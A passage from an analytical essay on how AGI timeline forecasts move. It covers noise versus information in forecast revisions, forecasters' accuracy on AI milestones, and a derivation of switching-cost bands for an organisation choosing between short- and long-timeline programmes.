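Statisticians often describe this kind of series with a "random walk plus noise" model. In this model, the median a well-informed forecaster would give changes unpredictably from year to year, with variance *Q*. The published median equals that median plus an independent error with variance *R*. *Q* measures the information and *R* the noise.

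Each observed change is the true change plus this year's error minus last year's, so its variance is *Q* + 2*R*. Last year's error was added to the previous change and is subtracted from this one, which gives successive changes a correlation of −*R*/(*Q* + 2*R*). This correlation ranges from zero, when there is no noise, to −0.5, when there is only noise.

If *Q* = 1 and *R* = 4, in squared years, the observed changes have a variance of 9, and the correlation between successive changes is −4/9, or about −0.44. The published median typically moves three years at a time, while the ideal median moves one year. After a three-year move in either direction, the best guess is that the next change will reverse about 1.3 years of it.

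The calculation also works backwards. Someone who measured a variance of 9 and a correlation of −0.44 could recover *R* as 0.44 × 9, or about 4, and *Q* as 9 − 2*R*, or about 1. They would first need to remove the steady drift in the median that comes from time passing.

Longer intervals also help separate information from noise, because true changes accumulate while errors don't. A series that swings a lot each year but ends the decade close to where it started is mostly noise. In this example, the variance over ten years is 10*Q* + 2*R* = 18, so the median typically ends up about four years from where it started. If the yearly changes had been equally large but all information, the ten-year variance would have been 90, and the typical distance more than nine years.

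The model assumes that each year's errors are independent of the previous year's. If a mood lasts for two or three years, its effects look like information until it passes.

### Overreaction to weak news

People seem to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a series of problems with two equally likely possibilities and one clue, whose strength varied across 16 levels. People moved too far from 50% when the correct probability was below 60%, and not far enough when it was above about 67%. The switch came at 64%.

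With the weakest clues, people behaved as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. The formula fitted to the data implies that a clue that justifies 52% confidence would leave the average person at about 53%, and one that justifies 90% would leave them at about 83%. The first error is small, but it adds up for someone who receives a weak clue every day.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern where people had money at stake. They couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, so they used the time left before the outcome as a proxy. Today's news is a strong guide to tomorrow's share prices but a very weak one to prices in three months. For options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, the forecasts implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, and by the right amount or too little in the last two weeks. Betting on more than 20,000 sporting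 events showed a similar pattern, with hockey a partial exception.

Most AI news, such as another model release, is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2045, so these results predict that long-range forecasts will swing too much. As AGI gets closer, each piece of evidence about it should be stronger, and the usual mistake should become moving too little. The same report can lead to both mistakes. METR's November report was strong evidence about automated AI research in 2027, where forecasters may still have moved too little, but much weaker evidence about AGI by 2045.

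This extrapolates from laboratory puzzles and markets that settle within months. AGI forecasters also have to judge for themselves how strong the evidence is, and two of them can reason correctly and still disagree about that.

The experiment also found that people bought too many weak clues and too few strong ones. An organisation that checks the Metaculus median every week but never pays for a careful study of the evidence may be making the same mistake.

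### When forecasters read one another

Averaging many forecasts removes noise only if their errors are independent. If each of *n* forecasters has an error variance of *R*, and any two errors have a correlation of *c*, the average has an error variance of *R*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*). With *R* = 4 years² and 100 independent forecasters, the variance of the average is 0.04, a standard error of about ten weeks. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance is 2.02, a standard error of about 17 months. Increasing the group to 1,900, about the number on the strong Metaculus question, reduces the variance only to 2.00.

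Metaculus shows its community median to everyone, so forecasters' errors are likely to be correlated. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), David Johnston, who was forecasting weakly general AI on the site, said he tended to defer somewhat to the community. *Is Metaculus slow to update* describes a similar habit: its author tends to revisit a question when it reaches the front page, and usually moves his forecast towards the crowd's.

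Johnston's forecast shows how hard it is to separate deference from evidence. He had forecast 2034 when the community forecast 2042, and he moved to 2026 after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could use language and play games. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those skills, which the question requires. Gato removed that doubt, so it was real information for that question. Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

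Copying also makes forecasts slow to update. If everyone gives half the weight to their own view and half to last month's median, the median forecast closes only half the gap to the median of their own views each month, like the forecaster who went from 20% to 30% to 35%. An error shared by those views also enters and leaves the median forecast gradually. Noise makes successive revisions reverse direction, while copying makes them continue in the same direction, so their effects on the correlation between revisions can cancel out. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is free of either.

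### Trying the tests on AGI forecasts

The strong Metaculus question gives dates, but its published quartiles allow a rough estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles, and using Epoch AI's record for October 2022, gives the following:

| Reading | Median | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | about 2040 | 29% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 52% |
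| October 2025 | June 2033 | 37% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 37% |
| Latest, second half of 2026 | November 2030 | 51% |

The squared changes add up to about 0.095. Someone who started at 29% and updated correctly should expect a total of 0.21 by the time the answer is known, so the movement so far is unremarkable. Using only five readings doesn't bias the comparison, because the equality holds for any set of dates chosen without regard to the forecasts. However, uncertainty should have fallen by the same 0.095, and it has instead risen from 0.21 to 0.25, which is a slight sign of noise from a single path. The test also has very little power here, because it detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, and two of the four changes either started at or close to 50% or involved no movement.

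After February 2025 the probability moved only about 15 percentage points and then back, which means much of the apparent volatility comes from summarising the forecast by its median.

The random-walk-plus-noise model fails when applied to the median's recent changes. The median moved 3.6 years later between February 2025 and January 2026, then 3.0 years earlier by the latest reading. Taken alone, these two changes imply a correlation of about −1 between successive changes, but the model allows nothing below −0.5. Two changes are far too few to estimate a correlation, and measuring between turning points guarantees a reversal. The median also reversed in 2022, moving from June 2036 in July to July 2043 in September, then back to March 2038 before the following spring. It is hard to explain a seven-year delay in two months by anything that happened in AI that summer.

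The named forecasters' records look different and suggest underreaction, but chance could also explain them. Up to April 2026, Kokotajlo's successive revisions went in the same direction in six cases out of eight, and Lifland's did in five out of seven, leaving out one update in which he barely moved. A fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided about 14% of the time for Kokotajlo and 23% for Lifland. The two men also share evidence and a model, so their records are far from independent. Some of the moves to later dates in 2025 also partly reflected the way a median ordinarily drifts later as time passes.

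*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) treats the direction in which other forecasters have been moving as a reason to update now. This would be sound if forecasters underreact. But the wider group reversed direction in 2025 and again in 2026, so anyone who followed its last move would have been wrong both times. Within 2026 the same rule would have worked, because the forecasts published in April, August and November each put AGI earlier than the one before.

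AGI timeline forecasts have therefore tended to keep moving in the same direction over a few months but reverse over a year or more. Forecasters would produce this pattern if they picked up a shared mood from one another, but also if they responded correctly, if a little slowly, to AI progress that disappointed in 2025 and sped up in 2026.

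## Whether the revisions moved towards what happened

The revisions alone can't show whether forecasters were influenced by a shared mood or were following the evidence a little slowly, but comparing their predictions with outcomes can help. Although nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive, the same groups also predicted AI's test scores, revenue and ability to do particular tasks, and AI has since progressed faster than many of those predictions.

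### Scoring a revision

A standard way to score a probability is to take its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster moves from 20% to 30% when a well-informed forecaster would say 40%. Her average squared error falls from 0.28 to 0.25. If she had moved to 40%, it would have fallen to 0.24.

A single revision can move towards the outcome by luck, but over many questions, revisions based on information reduce a forecaster's error, while noise increases it. Let *p* be the old probability, *q* the new one and *x* the outcome. Then (*x* − *p*)² = (*x* − *q*)² + (*q* − *p*)² + 2(*x* − *q*)(*q* − *p*). If the forecaster updates correctly, the outcomes average to *q* whenever she says *q*, so the last term averages to zero and her squared error falls, on average, by the squared size of the revision. If *p* was already right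 and the revision was noise, her squared error rises by the same amount on average.

Dividing the fall in error by the squared size of the revision gives 1 if the revision was pure information and −1 if it was pure noise. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster moved too little. The forecaster who went from 20% to 30% has a ratio of 0.03/0.01, or 3, because she moved only halfway to the correct figure of 40%.

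Few groups ask the same short-range question twice before it resolves, so there is rarely enough data to calculate this ratio for AI. A cruder check is to see whether near-term milestones arrived earlier than forecast. If they did, revisions towards faster progress went in the right direction, at least for those milestones.

### Forecasts frozen before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and arguing in teams. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped forecasting on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

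One question resembled Metaculus's strong AGI question, with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AGI forecasts, reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and about a 21% chance that he would by 2050. The five AI specialists who answered gave 9% and 46%.

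These long-range forecasts were not very firm. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, which was lower than the chance they had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. The later survey defined AGI by its effect on labour and the economy, which may explain some of the difference. It also offered no reward for accuracy.

By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about what AI could do, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

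| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. They weren't too cautious about technology in general, since both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

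The teams had discussed whether to do that. According to Hadshar's collection of their arguments, one team split between people who projected the latest AI results forward and people who considered 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. The second approach is sensible when recent progress is probably temporary, but in this case the progress continued.

### Forecasts overtaken within months

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. It began with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The early surveys, which the institute calls waves, covered general progress, science and adoption. Later waves covered AI research, AGI dates and catastrophes,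 the last of these reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Reality has already passed or nearly reached several of the panel's forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
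| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

When that survey opened on 20 April, the METR record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days later, while people were still answering, the METR result raised the record most of the way to 3.4 hours.

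The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five, so it added two to the problems AI models had already solved. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025, but the site keeps changing its problems, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable.

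Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark generally raised scores. Someone who forecast 75% might have been allowing for questions that had no right answer, and part of the later rise may come from the corrections. The corrections can't explain all of the gap, since the forecast was for four years later.

Another group had forecast results on the same test much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of machine-learning research problems, 20 percentage points too low for a hacking test,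 and 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs.

By contrast, Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of the panel. People asked months earlier, with less evidence, came closer. This is fairly strong evidence that the panel underreacted, because the information needed for a better forecast was available.

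The panel then moved in the right direction. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, it forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had generally expected less impact, moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between the groups. But nearly three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point, and nobody will know until 2040 whether the revisions were large enough.

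### When revisions went the wrong way

AI researchers' forecasts of particular tasks provide a rare chance to compare two forecasts of the same thing with its outcome. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, lists the dates that researchers gave in 2016 and 2022, and when he and other judges thought AI had done each task. By early 2023, nine of the 32 tasks counted as done in his comparison with the 2022 answers:

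| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than it trained on | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
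| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Only the Python forecast moved closer to the truth. The other eight moved further from it, and the average error grew from about two years to nearly six, despite six more years of evidence. For three of the tasks, including Python, the researchers gave future dates for things AI had already done. ChatGPT achieved five more of the tasks three months after the survey, although the median forecasts for them were still four to ten years away.

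Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks of a task as "hard but feasible" may say six years in 2016 and six years again in 2022. The surveys partly fit this explanation, because the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between them. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

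Scoring the surveys in early 2023 makes revisions to later dates look worse than they were, because the comparison could include only tasks that AI had done by then. Researchers had moved their forecasts for two excluded tasks in the right direction, from 2020 to 2024 for beating the best players at *Angry Birds* and from about 2021 to 2027 for folding laundry.

The researchers revised their forecasts for hard mathematics in the right direction, but by much too little. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so the 2022 forecast was 29 years closer than the 2016 one but still 11 years too late. For problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, their median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054, yet AI seems to have solved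 one less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dated predictions about dozens of things, so its authors could estimate how fast each quantity was changing compared with the scenario. If a score took eight months to rise as much as the scenario predicted it would in six, it was rising at 75% of the scenario's pace.

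*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The 65% estimate grouped predictions by category before averaging. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

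They raised the estimate to about 75% in July and then, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise reflected faster AI progress. Part came from a change of method in August, when they removed old predictions from the calculation, including predictions of mid-2025 test scores that had proved too high. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects, and the public had become much less concerned about AI than predicted. Revenue, however, had exceeded the scenario's prediction. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

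The forecasters moved their AGI dates later in late 2025 and earlier again in 2026. This doesn't show that the first revision was wrong, because the 2026 dates are also forecasts and AGI may yet arrive in the 2030s. In August 2026 Lifland still thought that 2030, his old median for a superhuman coder, looked better than the model's date of December 2028. Three months later Lifland and colleagues expected a more advanced system in 2027.

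A fairer test uses only what the forecasters could have known at the time. Kokotajlo had said that progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, which was true, but the scenario had always been faster than his own forecast. It reached AGI about 27 months after publication, taking the middle of 2027. His median was 2028, about 39 months after publication, so he was in effect expecting 69% of the scenario's pace. Finding that the actual pace was 65% was a reason to add two or three months, but he added about two and a half years. Lifland's median of 2031 implied a pace of only 36%, so by this measure AI was ahead of his forecast when he moved it later.

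This calculation is crude, because the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, and a forecaster may expect the early stages to go quickly and the later ones slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After adjusting for that slowdown, their February grading still implied that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2028 and reach superintelligence by mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

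Most of the case for later dates came from corrections to the AI 2027 model. *Timelines Forecast* (2025) notes that within a month of publication, Lifland had changed the model in response to feedback, which made his timelines noticeably longer. These corrections removed noise that was already in the forecast, so this part of the swing is little evidence about AI.

The forecasters also couldn't have known how fast AI would advance in 2026. In December 2025, their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put revenue growth at about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the combined $30 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning would have grown to about $70 billion by the end of July, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then. On balance, moving the forecasts somewhat later was a fair response to a faulty model, but the forecasters moved them further than the progress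 they were measuring could justify.

### Who came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared each group's forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was, and he rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

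The company leaders look far worse in a tally of hits and misses. By September 2026, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses. The misses included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. A tally also treats a prediction that was six months too early the same as one that was ten years too early. Amodei's prediction missed its deadline, but by the following summer Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote 80% of its own code. Musk's had still not come true most of a year after its deadline.

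Todd's rule is hard to extend to AGI. Suppose a company head says AGI is two years away. If such people's predictions are typically up to a year too early, AGI will take two to three years. If events typically take up to three times as long as predicted, it will take two to six years. Both readings fit their record on six-month predictions equally well, and under the second, our organisation could defend either programme.

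Todd also explains two of his own mistakes, which many other forecasters probably shared. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, as they should be if the revisions were based on information.

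### From near milestones to AGI

Forecasting halfway between two trends can be reasonable. Someone who thinks the trends equally likely should land in between, and will turn out too low if the faster one continues. If nearly every forecast then proves too slow, that is one failure repeated across every question that depended on the same trend, rather than dozens of separate failures.

Whether the results were independent makes a large difference to how far a reader should change her forecast. Suppose she trusts two groups of forecasters equally. One gives AGI a 50% chance within five years and the other gives it 10%, so she averages them to get 30%. Suppose also that the first group gave the four AI results in the XPT the same chances as the experts did, and the second gave them the same chances as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the first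 group by about 65 to 1, and her chance of AGI would rise to 49%. If all four came from one burst of progress, they should count roughly as a single result that the first group thought 25% likely and the second 10%, and her chance would rise only to 39%.

Even that assumes people who expect AGI soon are better at predicting the next year or two, and the evidence for this is weak. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, although the questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI. Epoch AI made a more direct comparison. Among its 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later. But 90% of the group expected it by 2040, so the survey is weak evidence about people with very long timelines.

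Some people with long timelines would also have predicted the high scores, because they doubt that tests measure what matters. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that most test designers never check whether a good score goes with the ability they care about, and that the answers soon leak into the data used to train new models. Those are good reasons to discount a jump in SWE-bench scores, but they don't apply to a theorem nobody had proved, because there was no proof to leak.

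The choice of tasks can affect the result even without leaks. In January 2026 Cotra chose ten tasks for the year, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five and about a 20% chance for each of the others. She should therefore have expected about five successes by December. When she scored the tasks on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had definitely or probably achieved three of the easier ones and, at least in spirit, one of the harder ones, a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. But no AI had organised a wedding, and she couldn't find a clear case of one organising a child's birthday party. She had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which she pointed out favours AI.

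Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a related objection about the forecasters with the best records. They did well by extrapolating straight-line trends in AI capability when others thought the results absurd. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was mostly right about chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. If governments and the economy increasingly determine how quickly AI develops, skill at extrapolating these trends will be less useful.

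Forecasters with long timelines have been most accurate about the economy. Most of them, like Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a small underestimate in line with the usual pattern. Revenue is an exception, since even Epoch AI's bullish forecasters expected only $16 billion for the end of 2025, about half the true figure. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but companies' spending on AI still grew much faster than people had predicted.

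The evidence that forecasters underreacted is therefore strongest for well-specified tasks, including mathematics and code. This supports moving forecasts of automated AI research earlier, because much of that work is code and experiments with measurable results. It gives much less reason to move FAOL forecasts earlier, because FAOL also requires machines that can do surgery, retail work and every other occupation. An organisation whose long programme would lose its value once AI could do AI research should give these results more weight than one whose plans depend on when AI can do every job.

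## How switching costs and volatility set the width of the band

An organisation that knows how far to trust a forecast must still decide how much the forecast should move before changing programme. Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms wait to invest until the price of their product is well above its long-run average cost, and that once in business they put up with losses for a long time before closing. His 1989 model of a firm that can enter and leave a market has two trigger prices, a high one for entering and a lower one for leaving. At prices between the two, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing.

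*The Economics of Inaction* (Stokey, 2008) covers a family of such models. When acting has a fixed cost, adjustments are rare and large. A temporary change can therefore have permanent effects, which economists call hysteresis. If the forecast time to AGI falls from six years to two and then returns to six, an organisation with a band from three to eight years will change programme and not change back.

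### Deriving the width

Suppose our organisation's short programme produces one unit of value a year if AGI arrives within five years and nothing otherwise, while the long programme does the reverse. If *p* is the chance of AGI within five years, the short programme is worth *p* a year on average and the long one 1 − *p*. The short programme's yearly advantage is then *x* = 2*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is 50% and 0.4 when *p* is 70%.

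Let σ be the volatility of *x*, the standard deviation of its change over a year, and let *K* be the cost of each switch. If *K* = 0.5, a switch is equivalent to losing half a year's output from a well-chosen programme. For now, assume that *x* moves in many small steps, each equally likely to be up or down, that the cost of a switch is the same in both directions, and that the organisation cares as much about later years as about this one.

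Let *V*(*x*) be how much better off the organisation expects to be, from now on, if it is already running the short programme than if it is still running the long one. Inside the band it leaves either programme in place. Over a short time *dt*, the short programme earns an extra *x dt*, and *x* then changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²*dt*. Equal moves up and down cancel out unless the graph of *V* is curved, so the average change in *V* is ½σ²*V*″*dt*, where *V*″ measures the curvature. *V* already counts all future earnings, so this average change must exactly offset what the programme has just earned:

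½σ²*V*″ = −*x*

At the upper edge of the band, *h*, moving from the long programme to the short one is just worth the switching cost *K*, so *V*(*h*) = *K*. Above *h* the organisation would switch at once, so *V* stays at *K* however high *x* goes. *V* must also level off smoothly as it reaches *K*, so *V*′(*h*) = 0. If *V* met *K* at an angle, the organisation could do better by moving its threshold.

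The two programmes are symmetrical, so *V*(−*x*) = −*V*(*x*). Integrating the equation twice gives

*V*′ = *c* − *x*²/σ²

*V* = *cx* − *x*³/(3σ²)

The condition *V*′(*h*) = 0 makes *c* equal to *h*²/σ². Then *V*(*h*) = *h*³/σ² − *h*³/(3σ²) = 2*h*³/(3σ²). This must equal *K*, so

*h* = (3*K*σ²/2)^(1/3)

De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, reach the same formula for a trader who always holds either the largest permitted bet on a rising price or the largest permitted bet on a falling one. In our example it gives these bands:

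| Switching cost *K* | Volatility σ | Half-width *h* | Start short programme when *p* reaches | Return to long programme when *p* falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.0625 (about three weeks' output) | 0.3 | 0.20 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.0005 (about four hours' output) | 0.3 | 0.04 | 52% | 48% |

Doubling the volatility widens the band by 59%, while doubling the cost would widen it by only 26%.

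De Lataillade's team also explain the threshold in words. Suppose *x* is just below *h* and the organisation is deciding whether to switch now or wait. If *x* rises to *h* first, the organisation would have switched anyway, so switching early adds no switching cost. If *x* falls to −*h* first, the organisation will have incurred the cost *K* twice, by switching and then switching back, when waiting would have avoided both. The threshold is the point where the extra earnings in the meantime just cover this risk.

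With *K* = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, if *x* is 0.01 below the threshold, it has about a 1.2% chance of falling to the other edge before rising to the threshold. The expected waste is 1.2% of 2*K*, or 0.012, and the expected extra earnings before *x* reaches either edge are also about 0.012. If the volatility doubled and the band stayed the same, *x* would reach an edge in a quarter of the time, so the expected extra earnings would fall to a quarter, but the chance of having to switch back would be unchanged. The organisation should therefore wait for a larger advantage before it switches.

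### Why small costs still produce a wide band

An organisation that ignored the chance that it would later change its mind would switch as soon as the total advantage exceeded *K*. If it expected today's *x* to last ten years, it would switch at *x* = 0.05, when *p* was only 52.5%. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) warns traders against a similar rule, trading whenever the signal exceeds the cost, because today's decision affects which trades they will have to make and pay for later.

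The band's width is proportional to the cube root of the switching cost *K*, so it shrinks much more slowly than *K* does. If *K* fell to a thousandth of its value, the band would still be a tenth as wide. A random walk takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance, so halving the band's width makes the organisation switch roughly four times as often, but only halves the largest disadvantage it tolerates. That disadvantage is already small near the break-even point, so avoiding it rarely justifies a switch, even when *K* is low.

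Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, derived explicit formulas to show why hysteresis matters even when a decision costs little to reverse. In one of his examples, a firm pays a small fee whenever it changes its prices. He found hysteresis a hundred times larger than under the assumptions of earlier models.

The effect is even stronger for a large funder that can choose any split between short and long programmes and pays a fixed cost each time it changes the split. Near the best split, the loss grows with the square of the error, so a slightly wrong split loses very little. The width of the band is then proportional to the fourth root of the switching cost, so cutting that cost by a factor of 10,000 would narrow the band only tenfold.

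### Adding noise

The derivation assumed that the organisation knows *x*, but in practice the organisation has only a noisy forecast of it. In the random-walk-plus-noise model, *Q* is the variance of the yearly changes in the ideal median, and *R* is the variance of the error in the published median.

Suppose that, just before this year's reading, the organisation's estimate of the ideal median has an error variance of *S*. The best way to combine the two is to move the estimate a fraction *g* = *S*/(*S* + *R*) of the way towards the reading, which gives more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. The running estimate this produces is called a filtered estimate.

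After the reading, the error variance falls from *S* to *SR*/(*S* + *R*), a drop of *S*²/(*S* + *R*). Over the next year the ideal median moves again, which adds *Q*. Eventually the yearly drop and the yearly rise balance:

*S*²/(*S* + *R*) = *Q*

With *Q* = 1 and *R* = 4, this becomes *S*² = *S* + 4, so *S* is about 2.56 and *g* is 2.56/6.56, or 39%. If the organisation's estimate matched the published median and the median then moved three years earlier, the estimate would move about 1.2 years earlier. If the published median stayed at its new level, the estimate would cover 63% of the three-year shift after two readings and 86% after four.

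The filtered estimate is exactly as volatile as the ideal median. Each year it changes by *g* times the gap between the new reading and the old estimate. That gap has variance *S* + *R*, so the change has variance *g*²(*S* + *R*), which equals *S*²/(*S* + *R*), or *Q*. Successive changes are also uncorrelated, so the filtered estimate behaves like the random walk in the band formula.

The value of each programme changes in proportion to *x*, so the organisation needs only its best estimate of *x* to choose between them. It can therefore apply the original band to the filtered estimate. Noise makes the organisation slower to respond and more likely to be running the wrong programme, but it is not a reason to widen the band.

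Using the volatility of published forecasts would make the band too wide. In this example, their yearly changes have a variance of *Q* + 2*R* = 9. Putting 9 in the formula instead of 1 makes the band 9^(1/3), or about 2.1, times as wide as it should be. If *x* moves roughly in proportion to the median and its true volatility is 0.3, the upper edge rises from 0.41 to 0.85. The organisation would then keep its long programme until the chance of AGI within five years reached 92%, even though it should have switched at 70%.

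The opposite mistake is to use the right band but compare it with the raw forecast. The raw *x* would typically move by 0.9 in a year, more than the band's width of 0.81, so the organisation would often switch because of noise.

*Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (Cohen, Henckel and colleagues, 2018) combines a filter with a fixed switching cost and shows that staying inside the band is equivalent to a statistical test. The agent keeps its old view until the new estimate differs from it by enough standard errors, and fewer are needed when the data are poor.

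Suppose that, in our example, the right threshold is two years from the break-even point. When *R* = 4, the filtered estimate has a standard error of 1.25 years, so an estimate at the threshold is 1.6 standard errors from break-even, or about 89% confidence in a two-sided test. If forecasts were better and *R* were 1, the standard error would be 0.79 years and the same threshold would mean about 99% confidence. An organisation that always required 95% confidence would therefore act too late when forecasts were poor and too early when they were good.

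### When forecasts move too slowly

If forecasters underreact, the organisation should correct in the opposite direction. When each update typically closes half of the remaining gap, it should expect a further move as large as the last one. Suppose the published forecasts have raised *x* from 0.15 to 0.30. The corrected estimate is 0.45, so the organisation should switch now, even though the published figure is still well inside the band. Gârleanu and Pedersen's *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* gives investors similar advice, to "aim in front of the target" when they can predict where it is going.

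Underreaction also understates how volatile forecasts should be. If forecasters move only halfway to the forecast the evidence supports each time they update, their published changes have a third of the variance they would have if forecasters moved all the way. A band calculated from the published changes would then be about 30% too narrow. The organisation should correct the forecast for underreaction before measuring the volatility it uses to set the band.

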